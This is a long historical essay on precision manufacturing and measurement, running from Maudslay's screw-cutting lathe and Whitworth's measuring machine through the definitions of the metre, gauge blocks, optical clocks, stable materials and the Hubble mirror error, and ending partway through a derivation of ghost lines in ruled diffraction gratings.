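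The first lead screw had to be made without a lathe that already had one. According to Roe, Maudslay pressed a hardened, crescent-shaped knife at a slight angle against a turning cylinder of wood, tin or soft brass. The knife bit in and forced the cylinder to move along its axis while a second tool cut the thread. For a cylinder of diameter d and a knife at angle α, the pitch is πd tan α. Cutting four threads to the inch on a one-inch cylinder requires an angle of about 4.5 degrees, and an error of one arcminute changes the pitch by nearly 0.4 per cent. Maudslay set the angle with a large graduated wheel and a tangent screw, the same kind of mechanism that Ramsden had used to divide circles. He made hundreds of screws this way, and they reportedly agreed with one another remarkably well.

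Maudslay checked the work with a bench micrometer that he called the Lord Chancellor, because its readings were final. It had two flat jaws, one of which moved on a screw with a dial of 100 divisions. James Nasmyth, who worked beside him, recalled that it could show differences of a thousandth of an inch (25 micrometres). According to other accounts, it could show differences a tenth that size.

### Rival claims to the lathe

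Nearly every element of Maudslay's lathe existed before he was born. The French engineer Jacques Besson illustrated a lathe with a lead screw in 1569. A French book of 1741 shows one with gears between the screw and the work, and at about the same time Hindley swapped gears to cut different pitches. Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide rest around 1750. Another Frenchman, Senot, built a screw-cutting lathe in 1795. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda point out in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020) that nobody in France developed either machine further, and that historians know nothing else about Senot, not even his first name.

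Roe doubted that Ramsden's lathe had existed, because he could find no picture or description of it. But the Board of Longitude's terms obliged Ramsden to describe the lathe as well as the engine, so Roe's doubt seems misplaced. The lathe also weakens Roe's claim that Maudslay originated the idea of using one lead screw with changeable gears.

David Wilkinson of Rhode Island, no relation to the ironmaster, patented a lathe in 1798. It lacked change gears and could cut only one pitch, but it handled heavier work than Maudslay's. Surviving records show that he sold one lathe and a few parts. But by 1848, American public armouries were using about 200 lathes based on his design, and a Senate committee recommended paying him $10,000.

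Roe credits Maudslay on the principle that credit belongs to whoever first made an invention good enough to spread. That seems fair as a judgement of influence, but Maudslay's machine came more than two centuries after Besson's picture, so a shortage of ideas can hardly explain the delay. *Methods of Machine Shop Work* (Halsey, 1914) offers two other explanations for such gaps. Some inventions appeared before the supporting crafts could make them useful. Others would have worked at once but lay dormant "through nothing but indifference and inertia".

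Both may apply to the lathe. A light wooden frame bends too much to cut iron accurately, and the people who bought elaborate lathes before 1790 were often wealthy hobbyists who turned ornaments. Maudslay's customers wanted metal parts in quantity. Joseph Bramah, whose workshop Maudslay managed before opening his own, had patented a lock so intricate that even the best hand workers couldn't make as many as he wanted. The two men built special tools to make it. Between about 1800 and 1808, Maudslay built 44 machines, mostly designed by Marc Isambard Brunel, to make pulley blocks for the navy. With these machines, ten unskilled men did the work of 110 skilled ones.

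### Planing machines

A planing machine cuts flat surfaces by sliding the work in a straight line under a tool, which shifts sideways a little after each pass. Before it existed, workers flattened iron with chisels and files. Maudslay could file a surface so flat that no error showed against a standard plate, but few others could, and large surfaces took a very long time.

Richard Roberts, who had worked for Maudslay, built a planer in Manchester in 1817, and it is probably the oldest that survives. Its table measures 52 by 11 inches (132 by 28 centimetres). Chisel and file marks on its bed and guideways indicate that Roberts made it without using another planer. It is an unusually clear example of hand tools being used to make a machine that could do routinely what had previously taken exceptional skill.

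At least six people in Britain have some claim to having invented the planer, and most of them built their machines between 1814 and 1821. Matthew Murray in Leeds, who needed flat faces for steam engine valves, kept his in a locked room. The most likely reason so many people built the same machine within a few years is that they all needed it and had recently become able to make it.

Joseph Clement, another of Maudslay's former employees, later built a planer that could take work six feet (1.8 metres) square. Its bed ran on rollers so even that a piece of paper under one of them would reportedly stop all the others, which suggests that they matched to within about a tenth of a millimetre. Clement charged 18 shillings a square foot and earned about £10 in a twelve-hour day, so the machine planed roughly 11 square feet (one square metre) a day. It was the only planer of its size for more than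 ten years, and for many years it ran day and night. Other shops could send Clement their largest work, but they had to wait their turn.

### Whitworth's measuring machine and standard threads

Joseph Whitworth worked for both Maudslay and Clement before he opened his own shop in Manchester in 1833. He held that good work depended on a true plane and the ability to measure, and that measurement was impossible without the plane. At Maudslay's he had refined the three-plate method by scraping the plates to a finish instead of grinding them together. Loose grinding powder cuts wherever it collects, but a worker can control where a scraper removes metal.

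In 1856 Joseph Whitworth showed the Institution of Mechanical Engineers a machine that could detect a difference in length of a millionth of an inch (25 nanometres). It held a bar between two flat, parallel faces and moved one of them with a screw of 20 threads to the inch. A wheel with 200 teeth turned the screw, and a second wheel, with 250 marks, advanced the first by one tooth per turn. Turning the second wheel by one mark therefore moved the face by 1/(20 × 200 × 250) of an inch, or one millionth. The operator judged contact using a small loose plate between the faces. Friction held the plate up until the gap became very slightly too wide, and then the plate fell.

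The machine could compare the lengths of two bars, but it could not measure either one in inches. Even the comparison needed great care, since a steel bar one inch long grows by a millionth of an inch when it warms by less than a tenth of a degree. For everyday work, Whitworth claimed only that it was easier to work to a ten-thousandth of an inch with solid gauges than to a hundredth with the lines on a two-foot rule.

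Whitworth's standard for screw threads required no new accuracy. Every shop had its own threads, so a bolt from one seldom fitted a nut from another. Whitworth collected bolts from workshops all over England and averaged their threads. The sides met at about 55 degrees, so he adopted that angle for every size. He rounded off a sixth of the full triangle's depth at the top and another sixth at the bottom, which reduced the depth from 0.96 to 0.64 times the pitch. He argued in 1841 that no calculation could identify the best thread, and that it mattered much more for everyone to use the same one. Most of the country used his standard by 1860.

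Whitworth's success may have slowed further progress. Halsey writes that new English toolmakers copied Whitworth's designs, because the best recommendation for any machine was that it was as good as his. Development in Britain nearly stopped until the early 1900s. People commonly blamed trade unions, and Halsey agrees that their opposition to more productive machines contributed. In the United States, people often founded machine tool firms because they had a new idea to sell.

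### Did workshops hold back the difference engine?

Charles Babbage's difference engine is the best-known example of a machine supposedly designed before workshops could build it. Babbage wanted to print mathematical tables without human error, and his method reduces the calculation to addition. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and the gaps between those are always 2. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next gap, 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. The same method works for any polynomial, though those of higher degree need more layers of differences. In the engine, columns of numbered wheels stored the differences, and the mechanism added each column to the next.

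Babbage hired Clement to make the parts, and work began in earnest in 1824. The full design required about 25,000 parts. Clement's shop, which never employed more than about thirty people, had finished roughly half when he and Babbage fell out in 1833, largely over money and a plan to move the work. Clement kept the special tools he had made for the job, as the custom of the trade allowed. The government formally abandoned the project in 1842, after spending about £17,000.

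A section assembled in 1832 worked, which suggests that Clement's parts were good enough. In the 1980s London's Science Museum decided to build Babbage's second, simpler design, from the late 1840s. The engineers used modern machines but made the parts to the accuracy they had measured on Clement's surviving ones, about two thousandths of an inch (50 micrometres). They also corrected some mistakes in the drawings. The calculating section, with about 4,000 parts, worked in 1991, and they finished the printer in 2002.

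The museum's engine rules out the simplest explanation for Babbage's failure, that period workshops could not make accurate enough parts. It is weaker evidence about cost, because modern machine tools turn out thousands of similar parts far more cheaply than Clement could. The work of Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, is a better test of cost. With much less money than Babbage, they had a working difference engine by 1843 and a full-sized one in 1853. Theirs was smaller than Babbage's, handling 15 digits and four layers of differences, but it printed tables. Babbage's failure therefore seems to have been due more to the size of his design, his management of the project and the price of Clement's labour than to the accuracy of the tools.

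### What skilled craftsmen contributed

Kelly and colleagues used the 41 counties of England to test whether it mattered where the first good mechanics lived. It would have mattered little if the machines alone had been enough. They wanted to explain why some counties had a larger share of their men working in textiles by 1831. To estimate each county's mechanical skill in the 1790s, they counted the mechanics and toolmakers among men aged 60 or over in the 1851 census, grouping them by county of birth. Most of these men would have begun their training in the late 1790s.

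Skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in textile employment between counties. A county with 1 per cent more skilled men had about 2 per cent more textile employment, and one with 1 per cent higher wages had about 6 per cent less. Literacy, local banks and nearby coal explained almost nothing. In the final version, published under the same title, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) again found little role for these three.

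Early textile mills could have attracted the mechanics, rather than the reverse. To check this, the researchers estimated skill from the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, before the mills existed. They expected training to be cheap where metalworkers were plentiful. Using these prices did not change the results. Skill also did little to explain where shoemaking, food processing and other trades with old techniques were located, as one would expect if it mattered mainly for new machinery.

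Forty-one counties is a small sample, and apprenticeship prices may reflect other local differences that also affected textiles. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Insurance policies for mills in the 1790s often listed the machinery as "clockmaker's work", and in 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that cotton mills had hired away so many of London's clock and instrument makers that ordinary work suffered. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied 759 mechanics and engineers and argue that Britain's advantage lay in craftsmen who could adapt and improve inventions, wherever they were made. In his 2019 lecture *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, Mokyr likewise credits skilled workers with turning inventors' plans and models into working machines.

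The study measures where machines spread, not how accurate they were. The best evidence for accuracy is the line of training from Bramah to Maudslay, and then to Clement, Roberts, Nasmyth and Whitworth. Maudslay standardised the threads in his own shop, Clement extended the system and sold taps and dies for it, and Whitworth, who had worked for both men, spread standard threads across the country. Drawings of lathes had been available since 1569, but someone who watched Maudslay file a surface flat learned things that no drawing showed.

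### From the micrometre to the nanometre

In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi, who had coined the word "nanotechnology" nine years earlier, published a chart of machining accuracy over the twentieth century. Its three lines, for ordinary workshops, precision work and the most accurate processes of the day, fall fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale. Taniguchi extended them to 2000 and predicted 1 micrometre for ordinary work, 10 nanometres for precision work and 1 nanometre for the best. Later versions of the chart extend the lowest line to just under a nanometre around 2010.

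Whether he was right depends on what one measures. The best diamond-cutting machines now leave surfaces with a roughness of about a nanometre or less, and their controllers sense position even more finely. But the overall shape of the parts they cut is usually accurate only to a fraction of a micrometre. A part can be very smooth and still have the wrong shape, as Hubble's mirror did. The lowest line cannot fall much further, since atoms in a solid are a few tenths of a nanometre apart.

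The chart can also obscure the fact that people made some things accurate to 100 nanometres by hand long before machine tools could. William Herschel was polishing telescope mirrors by hand in the 1780s, and a mirror has to be accurate to a fraction of a wavelength of light to give a sharp image. He could achieve this because two surfaces rubbed together at random tend to become spherical, and a simple optical test shows the remaining error. Machine tools extended such accuracy to other shapes and materials, and made it much less dependent on the person doing the work.

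*Some in-process measurement challenges for ultra precision production* (Shore, 2016) describes a grinding machine that engineers at Cranfield University in England built for prototype segments of the Extremely Large Telescope, each about 1.5 metres across. The machine took about 20 hours to grind a segment to an average error of less than a micrometre. Polishers then reduced the error on a test segment of similar size to 17 nanometres. Speed mattered as much as accuracy, because making the mirror's segments at the earlier Keck telescopes' rate of one a month would have taken 66 years.

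Cranfield also cut the cavity for what Shore calls the most accurate thermometer in history. The thermometer measures temperature from the speed of sound in a gas and is accurate to about 0.0002 degrees. Its cavity is deliberately slightly out of round, and the surface had to be within 1.5 micrometres of the intended shape. A measuring probe would have scratched the finished metal, so the engineers measured the cavity just before the last cut, which removed less than 2 micrometres.

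### Counting the steps

| Date | Tool | Accuracy or smallest difference detected | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1774–76 | Wilkinson's boring mill | About 1 mm across a 1.27 m bore | Watt's steam engine |
| Mid-1770s | Ramsden's dividing engine | Steps of 10 arcseconds | Accurate sextants in quantity |
| 1797–1800 | Maudslay's lathe and bench micrometer | Differences of 25 µm or less | Interchangeable screws, finely divided scales |
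| 1817–1820s | Planers of Roberts and Clement | Parts of Clement's difference engine alike to about 50 µm | Flat machine beds, engine valves, looms |
| 1856 | Whitworth's measuring machine | Differences of 25 nm | Comparison of solid gauges |
| By 2016 | Cranfield's grinding machine | Under 1 µm over 1.5 m | Telescope segments ready for polishing |
| By 2016 | Polishing guided by an interferometer | 17 nm over 1.5 m | Finished mirror segments |

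The rows form more than one chain. Wilkinson's boring mill did not depend on Ramsden's work, and Roberts could cut the first planer's bed by hand. The longest chain before 1860 probably runs from a well-divided circle to Maudslay's first lead screws, then to the fine screws and flat-bedded machines of the 1820s, and finally to Whitworth's measuring machine. This chain spans about four manufacturing generations in eighty years. A modern telescope segment requires perhaps three more: precision grinding machines, machines that measure with lasers and correct themselves by computer, and polishing that removes a few nanometres at a chosen spot. Lasers and computers have long chains of their own, so the true number may be higher.

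Between Boulton's cylinder and the polished segment, the error on a part more than a metre across fell from about a millimetre to about 20 nanometres, a factor of 50,000. Over seven generations, the average gain was nearly fivefold per generation, between the doubling and the tenfold gain considered in the previous section. The error halved about every 15 years on average. Comparing a bored cylinder with polished glass is crude, though, and the gain per generation would be smaller if the comparison began with Herschel's mirrors.

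The completion dates alone don't show what delayed each tool. Watt seems to have been waiting for an idea. The idea of the slide rest existed for generations before enough people wanted what it could make, or could build one stiff enough to cut iron. Babbage ran out of money and goodwill. In most other cases, a missing idea, a lack of demand and slow construction would all leave the same gap in the record, and nobody can test which mattered by repeating the eighteenth century with Whitworth's knowledge.

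The tools were often quick to build. Wilkinson bored a cylinder within about a year of his idea, and Roberts built his planer the same year he opened his Manchester shop. The whole sequence of seven tools took two and a half centuries. Just building them would surely take longer than the decade or so implied by a year or two each, because the later machines were much harder to build than a planer. A better estimate would have to come from cases where people already knew what to build but still had to make the tools.

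## Standards of length and stable materials

Whitworth's measuring machine could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch between two bars, but it could not establish how long an inch was. Often that doesn't matter. A mechanic who makes both a piston and its cylinder only has to fit one to the other. But if the piston comes from another town, both makers need the same unit. If their rules differ by one part in a thousand, a piston meant to be 50 millimetres across will be 50 micrometres too large or too small, and it will jam or leak.

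Smaller disagreements lasted well into the twentieth century. The American inch was about 25.40005 millimetres and the British inch about 25.39998, a difference of three parts in a million. This was too small to matter for steam engines, but over a metre it comes to 3 micrometres, more than half of a 5-micrometre tolerance. In 1959 both countries and four others adopted an inch of exactly 25.4 millimetres.

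### From a metal bar to the speed of light

The revolutionary government of France wanted to base its unit of length on nature. The metre was to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator, and surveyors measured the meridian between Dunkirk and Barcelona to determine its length. Their result was slightly wrong, as Layer explains in *Length*, a short history published by NIST, but the French kept the platinum bar they had made from the survey as the standard. From 1799 the metre was the distance between the bar's polished ends, which people could reproduce to roughly 10 micrometres.

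In 1889 an international conference replaced the earlier standard with a bar of platinum-iridium alloy and defined the metre as the distance between two fine lines on the bar at 0 °C. Member countries received copies, which they could compare through microscopes to within 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres. Penzes writes in *Time Line for the Definition of the Meter* that the United States sent its copy, No. 27, back to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, for rechecking four times before 1960.

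Nobody can find out whether a master bar has changed length, because it is one metre long by definition. If it shrank by a micrometre, everything else would measure longer. Layer concludes that people could state the uncertainty of the copies but never the accuracy of the prototype.

Wavelengths of light could replace the metal bar as a standard, because atoms of the same isotope emit the same wavelengths everywhere and do not wear. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested using a wavelength of sodium light in 1859. In 1892 Albert Michelson used his interferometer to measure the prototype bar as 1,553,164.13 wavelengths of red cadmium light. The conference replaced the bar in 1960, when it defined the metre as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of an orange line of krypton-86. Different krypton lamps agreed to about 4 parts in 10⁹, or 4 nanometres in a metre, but only when run under conditions in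 which the wavelength shifts caused by gas pressure and electric fields cancelled out. The light waves also stayed in step over less than a metre, so nobody could measure a whole metre bar at once.

Lasers removed that limit, and their wavelengths soon proved more reproducible than krypton's. Rather than choose a new definition whenever somebody built a better laser, the conference of 1983 fixed the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second. A metre is now the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. In practice nobody times a flash of light across a metre. Laboratories measure a laser's frequency f against an atomic clock and calculate its wavelength:

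λ = c / f

The usual red helium-neon laser, stabilised by iodine vapour, has a frequency f of about 473.6 trillion cycles per second and a wavelength λ of about 633 nanometres. Laboratories once needed a series of intermediate lasers and microwave sources to compare such a high frequency with a clock. Since about 2000, they have done it in one step with a frequency comb, a laser that emits many evenly spaced frequencies at once.

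| From | What sets the metre | Relative uncertainty | Over one metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1799 | Ends of a platinum bar | About 1 part in 10⁵ | 10 µm |
| 1889 | Lines on a platinum-iridium bar | 1 to 2 parts in 10⁷ (copies) | 0.1 to 0.2 µm |
| 1960 | Krypton wavelength | 4 parts in 10⁹ | 4 nm |
| 1983 | Speed of light, through an iodine-stabilised laser | 2.5 parts in 10¹¹ | 0.025 nm |

The 1983 definition of the metre is exact, so the last row gives the uncertainty of the laser. Workshops measure much less accurately because they work in air. Layer puts the uncertainty of the correction for air at about 1 part in 10⁷ even with the best sensors, or 0.1 micrometres in a metre, which is hardly better than comparisons between metal bars in 1889.

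### Gauge blocks

Few workshops in 1900 could have used an interferometer, and a factory needed a separate gauge for almost every dimension it checked. Carl Edvard Johansson, a machinist at the Swedish state rifle factory in Eskilstuna, had the idea of replacing these gauges with a small set of steel blocks that a user could stack to make almost any length. Mitutoyo's *History of The Gage Block* (2021) dates this idea to 1896.

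Johansson's classic set had 102 gauge blocks. Forty-nine ran from 1.01 to 1.49 millimetres in steps of 0.01, another 49 from 0.5 to 24.5 in steps of 0.5, and four measured 25, 50, 75 and 100. To make 67.86 millimetres, the user takes the 1.36 block to get the hundredths right, then adds the 16.5 and 50 blocks. The blocks can be combined to make about 20,000 lengths between 1 and 201 millimetres.

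Stacking blocks gives an accurate length only if the joints add almost nothing to it. Johansson's blocks had faces so flat and smooth that two would cling together when slid against each other, which machinists call wringing. The film left between them is around 10 nanometres thick. If each block is wrong by 0.1 micrometres and the errors are independent, a stack of three is typically wrong by about 0.17 micrometres. Johansson reportedly finished his early blocks at home on a converted sewing machine, which was good enough because the accuracy came from repeated measuring and correcting, as it had with Whitworth's plates.

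### How a calibration chain works

*The Gage Block Handbook* (Doiron and Beers, 1995) describes gauge blocks as industry's primary method of standardising dimensional measurements. A chain of comparisons connects the blocks with the definition of the metre. A national laboratory checks a working laser against an iodine-stabilised one, then uses the working laser to measure its master blocks by interferometry. A calibration company sends its blocks to the laboratory, which compares them with the masters by touching both with a probe. The probe need not be very accurate because it measures only the small difference between the blocks. The company compares a factory's blocks with its own in the same way, and the factory's inspectors use their blocks to set their micrometers.

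Each link in the chain adds some uncertainty. Plausible figures for short blocks are 25 nanometres for the laboratory's masters, 50 more for the company's comparison and 100 more for the factory's. If the errors are independent, the total is √(25² + 50² + 100²), or about 115 nanometres. Most of it comes from the last link, so a better laser at the top of the chain would barely help the factory. An uncertainty of 115 nanometres is small enough for parts with a tolerance of 5 micrometres.

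### Optical clocks and the next definition of the second

The metre now depends on the second, defined since 1967 as 9,192,631,770 cycles of a microwave signal that caesium atoms absorb and emit. The best caesium clocks are accurate to about 1 part in 10¹⁶. Optical clocks lock a laser to an atom that responds to visible or near-infrared light, whose cycles are tens of thousands of times shorter. The best optical clocks have systematic uncertainties a hundred times lower than those of caesium clocks, according to BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the Redefinition of the Second*.

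Progress has been quick. *High-Stability Single-Ion Clock with 5.5×10⁻¹⁹ Systematic Uncertainty* (2025) reported a record in April with a single aluminium ion. In December, Arnold, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported an uncertainty of about 1.2 parts in 10¹⁹ from lutetium ions in *Lu⁺ optical frequency references with accuracy verified at the 19th digit*. The calcium clock in *A Liquid-Nitrogen-Cooled ⁴⁰Ca⁺ Ion Optical Clock with a Systematic Uncertainty of 4.6×10⁻¹⁹* (2025) needs liquid nitrogen and four layers of magnetic shielding. The lutetium clocks run at room temperature with no shielding because lutetium responds so little to heat and magnetic fields.

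Builders estimate such figures from all the errors they know about, so comparisons between clocks matter more. Arnold and colleagues ran two lutetium clocks against each other for 200 hours. They corrected for gravity, which makes a higher clock run faster, though the correction was equivalent to a height difference of only about 4 millimetres. The clocks agreed to within 5.7 parts in 10¹⁹, which is nearly five times coarser than the accuracy the team claims. The same team built both clocks, so the comparison could have missed an unknown effect common to both.

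Comparing clocks in separate laboratories is a harder test. *International Optical Clock Comparison Using the European Optical Fiber Network* (2026) reports two months of comparisons between seven clocks at national institutes in Italy, France, Britain and Germany. The independently developed British and German ytterbium-ion clocks agreed to within 7.7 parts in 10¹⁸, close to but short of the 5 parts in 10¹⁸ between institutes required by the international roadmap for redefining the second. Over long distances, surveyors know relative heights only to a few centimetres, which alone leaves an uncertainty of about 2 parts in 10¹⁸.

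Under BIPM's timetable, the General Conference was to review progress in October 2026 and is to make the decision at its 2030 meeting. The main choice is between a single kind of atom and a weighted average of several.

More accurate clocks will not help anyone make a more accurate part. A caesium clock already fixes the length of the metre to within 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton, and the lasers and air involved in measuring length introduce far larger errors.

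### A unit that nobody has to inherit

Until 1960, a country that wanted a standard metre had to get a metal bar from someone who already had one. Now it needs the equipment to apply two defined values, the caesium frequency of 9,192,631,770 hertz and the speed of light of 299,792,458 metres per second. Two institutes developed the British and German clocks separately, and the clocks agree about ten billion times more closely than any two metal bars did, which is good evidence that this method works.

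An iodine-stabilised laser, though, needs a gas discharge tube, very good mirrors, a sealed cell of pure iodine and fast electronics, whereas comparing bars took little more than microscopes and a steady temperature. People starting from bare hands would therefore reach the modern metre late, but they could manage without it for a long time by scratching two lines on a bar, calling the gap one unit and working consistently from that. They would need the metre only to exchange parts with others or to use published figures, and they could then convert all their drawings after measuring their bar once in metres. Anyone who can buy from today's industry can obtain the metre without an additional manufacturing generation.

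Defining the second as an average of several atomic transitions would make it slightly harder for a single laboratory to reproduce alone, as the BIPM acknowledges. One caesium clock would still be more than enough for length measurements.

### What happens when a bar warms by one degree

A shared unit lets makers agree on a length, but the part also has to keep that length. Comparing a workshop's pieces with one another cannot supply a stable material. A bar of length L that warms by ΔT grows by:

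ΔL = α × L × ΔT

Here α is the material's coefficient of thermal expansion. For steel it is about 11.5 millionths per degree, so a one-metre bar warmed by one degree grows by about 11.5 micrometres. Invar, an alloy of iron and nickel, expands about a tenth as much, and ultra-low-expansion glass expands even less.

| Material | α per °C | Growth of 1 m warmed by 1 °C | Warming that adds 1 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
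| Steel | 11.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 11.5 µm | 0.09 °C |
| Invar | About 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 µm | 0.8 °C |
| Ultra-low-expansion glass | Within 0.03 × 10⁻⁶ of zero | At most 0.03 µm | More than 30 °C |

Steel is often good enough, because a steel part and a steel gauge at the same temperature expand at the same rate. Errors arise when the materials differ. Aluminium expands about twice as much as steel, so an inspector who checks a one-metre aluminium part against a steel gauge at 25 °C instead of 20 °C will find it nearly 60 micrometres too long. Makers of gauge blocks long relied on steels selected for their stability and have more recently added carbides and ceramics, according to Warwickshire IAS's *Precision Gauge Blocks*.

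### Crucible steel

Steelmakers in early eighteenth-century England packed iron bars in charcoal and heated them for days. Carbon soaked in from the surface, so the outside of a bar was harder than the middle. The bars also contained threads of slag. Benjamin Huntsman, a Doncaster clockmaker, wanted more uniform steel for springs and pendulums. In the 1740s, near Sheffield, he melted these bars in closed clay pots at about 1,600 °C. The slag floated off and the carbon spread evenly through the liquid.

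Huntsman's main difficulty was finding a clay that would survive the heat, which took years of trials. Steelmakers in southern India had made steel in crucibles many centuries earlier, but Huntsman seems to have worked out the process independently. Uniform steel holds a hard, even edge, which made it valuable for the cutters, taps and dies of toolmakers such as Maudslay. Huntsman's process needed fuel and clay but no accurate machinery, so crucible steel developed alongside, but separately from, the series of advances that led from dividing engines to lathes.

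### Invar

Invar came out of metrology. In the 1890s Charles Édouard Guillaume, a physicist at BIPM, was looking for a cheaper metal than platinum-iridium for standards of length. A colleague had tested a nickel steel that expanded a surprising amount when heated. In 1896 Guillaume came across another that expanded about a third less than platinum. He persuaded a steelworks at Imphy, in central France, to supply a series of alloys with varying amounts of nickel, and found that the alloy with about 36 per cent nickel expanded least.

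He had no theory to guide his search. Physicists later traced the effect to magnetism, which holds the atoms of the alloy slightly further apart than they would otherwise be. Warming weakens the magnetism, and the resulting contraction nearly cancels the normal expansion.

Invar improved surveyors' measuring wires and the pendulums of clocks. A pendulum's period depends on the square root of its length, so with a steel rod, one degree of warming makes a clock lose half a second a day. With an invar rod, it loses about a twentieth of a second. Invar lengthens slowly with age, so users have to recalibrate instruments made from it.

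Guillaume needed instruments that could detect changes of a micrometre in a metre and a steelworks that could control the composition of its alloys. The BIPM had built such instruments to compare metre bars, and they helped him develop a material that allowed better measurement elsewhere.

### Optical glass

A lens needs glass that bends light equally throughout. Eighteenth-century opticians could cancel most of the coloured fringes in a telescope by pairing a lens of ordinary crown glass with one of flint glass, which contains lead. But the lead compounds sank in the melt and left streaks, so opticians could almost never get good pieces of flint more than about 10 centimetres across. Pierre-Louis Guinand, a Swiss craftsman, experimented for about twenty years before he found that stirring the melt with a fireclay rod mixed it evenly. He took the method to Bavaria, where Joseph von Fraunhofer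 improved it and in 1824 completed a telescope with a 24-centimetre lens.

Guinand and his family guarded the technique, which spread as people moved between glassworks. Even with stirring, makers had only a narrow range of glasses. In the early 1880s Otto Schott, a chemist, and Ernst Abbe, a physicist, began adding boron, phosphorus, barium and other elements to melts at Jena in Germany and measuring how each mixture bent light of different colours. By 1886 they were selling dozens of types of glass, and Abbe had used some of them in microscope lenses that brought three colours to the same focus instead of two.

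Schott and Guillaume, who measured a property while varying the recipe, developed their materials in a few years, faster than Huntsman and Guinand, who worked mostly by trial and error. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that good measurement shortens the search for a material even when nobody understands why the material works.

Ultra-low-expansion glass is silica with about 7 per cent titanium dioxide, which cancels nearly all of silica's small thermal expansion. Makers of chip-printing machines use it for mirrors. In *Improved systematic evaluation of a strontium optical clock with uncertainty below 1×10⁻¹⁸* (2025), researchers in Hefei, China, describe a clock whose laser gets its short-term steadiness from a cavity made of this material. Light bounces between two mirrors in the cavity, and if the gap grows by one part in 10¹⁵, the laser's frequency falls by the same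 fraction. The atoms, whose frequency is a constant of nature, are used to correct slow drift, but between corrections the clock depends on the cavity keeping its length.

### What a wrong reference did to Hubble

Hubble's main mirror was made of this glass, and its polishers had an accurate unit of length. But a misplaced lens in their testing device, the null corrector, led them to polish the mirror to the wrong shape, which they matched to within roughly 10 nanometres. The mirror was too flat at its edge by 2.2 micrometres, according to bad.technology's *Hubble Space Telescope Launches With a Blurry Mirror*. The error of about 250 nanometres mentioned earlier is the same fault expressed as an average over the reflected light at best focus.

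The mirror was about 200 times further from the correct shape than from the wrong shape it had been polished to, so more careful polishing could only have brought it closer to the wrong shape. The error came from a lens that was 1.3 millimetres out of place, a distance nearly 600 times larger than the resulting error in the mirror. Someone who knew where to look could have detected the misplaced lens with an ordinary ruler.

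The final tests against the faulty null corrector inevitably looked perfect. Only a reference without the same fault could expose the error, just as it takes a third plate to show that two matching plates are a dome and a bowl. *OPTI 521 synopsis* (2016), a University of Arizona course paper, attributes the lack of a full, independent test of the telescope before launch to tight limits on time and money.

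## Ruling engines for diffraction gratings

A diffraction grating is a polished surface with thousands of fine parallel grooves, which spread light into its colours. Physicists and astronomers use gratings in spectrographs to identify elements, since each element emits and absorbs light at its own wavelengths. The machine that cuts the grooves, a ruling engine, works much like Ramsden's dividing engine. A screw moves the polished blank forward a small step, a diamond draws one groove across it, and the cycle repeats perhaps a hundred thousand times.

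For about a century, the detail spectroscopists could see depended on a handful of ruling engines. Their builders left good records of what they tried, what went wrong and how many years the work took.

### What a grating does

Light from neighbouring grooves travels slightly different distances. If the light arrives at an angle α and leaves at an angle β, both measured from the perpendicular, and the grooves are d apart, the difference is d(sin α + sin β). The waves from all the grooves reinforce one another when this difference is a whole number of wavelengths:

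mλ = d(sin α + sin β)

In this grating equation, λ is the wavelength and the whole number m is the order. At 15,000 grooves to the inch, a common choice, the groove spacing d is 1.69 micrometres. If light arrives perpendicular to such a grating, green light of 546 nanometres leaves at 18.8 degrees in the first order, and red light of 656 nanometres at 22.8 degrees.

A grating's resolving power is the wavelength divided by the smallest difference in wavelength that it can separate. Splitting the two yellow lines of sodium, which are 0.6 nanometres apart, takes a resolving power of about 1,000. A grating with N grooves can reach mN at best. A small change in wavelength puts the light from each groove slightly out of step with the next, and once the lag across the whole grating reaches a full wavelength, the contributions cancel. For a ruled width W, the grating equation then gives:

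resolving power = mN = W(sin α + sin β) / λ

A grating's resolving power is proportional to the sum of the sines of the angles of incidence and diffraction. Neither sine can exceed 1, so the resolving power cannot exceed 2W/λ, where W is the ruled width and λ is the wavelength. Michelson (1915) therefore concluded in *The Ruling and Performance of a Ten Inch Diffraction Grating* that ruled width matters more than groove spacing. A grating 25 centimetres wide could in theory reach a resolving power of about 900,000 in green light.

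### How a screw produces false lines

Extra width helps only if the grooves stay evenly spaced all the way across. Harrison's *The Challenge of the Ruled Grating* (1950) describes a grating for which the engine rules the 180,000th groove a week or two after the first and must still place it within a millionth of an inch (25 nanometres) of its correct position. Over a width of 12 inches, that is one part in 12 million. At the time, the best engines had managed about one part in 7 million.

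A steady change in groove spacing from one edge of the grating to the other is harmless because it only moves the spectrum's focus, as the French physicist Cornu worked out in 1893. *Ruled Diffraction Gratings*, by the grating maker MKS, recounts that he ruled three gratings with deliberate errors to confirm this. Random errors spread a faint background between the lines, which Newport's *Scattered Light and Stray Light in Diffraction Gratings* says people used to call "grass" because they saw it in green mercury light. An error that repeats with every turn of the screw is more misleading because it produces false lines, called ghosts, on either side of each real one.

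To find how bright the ghosts are, suppose that a screw of pitch p pushes the grooves alternately ahead of and behind their proper places, by at most e. Groove n then lies at:

xₙ = nd + e sin(2πnd/p)

Moving a groove by e changes the path of its light by e(sin α + sin β), which by the grating equation equals mλe/d. A full wavelength is a phase of 2π, so the phase of the light swings back and forth by at most 2πme/d. When the swing is small, it has the same effect as adding two faint waves to the main one, each with an amplitude of half the swing. Brightness is proportional to the square of amplitude, so for each ghost:

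ghost brightness / line brightness ≈ (πme/d)²

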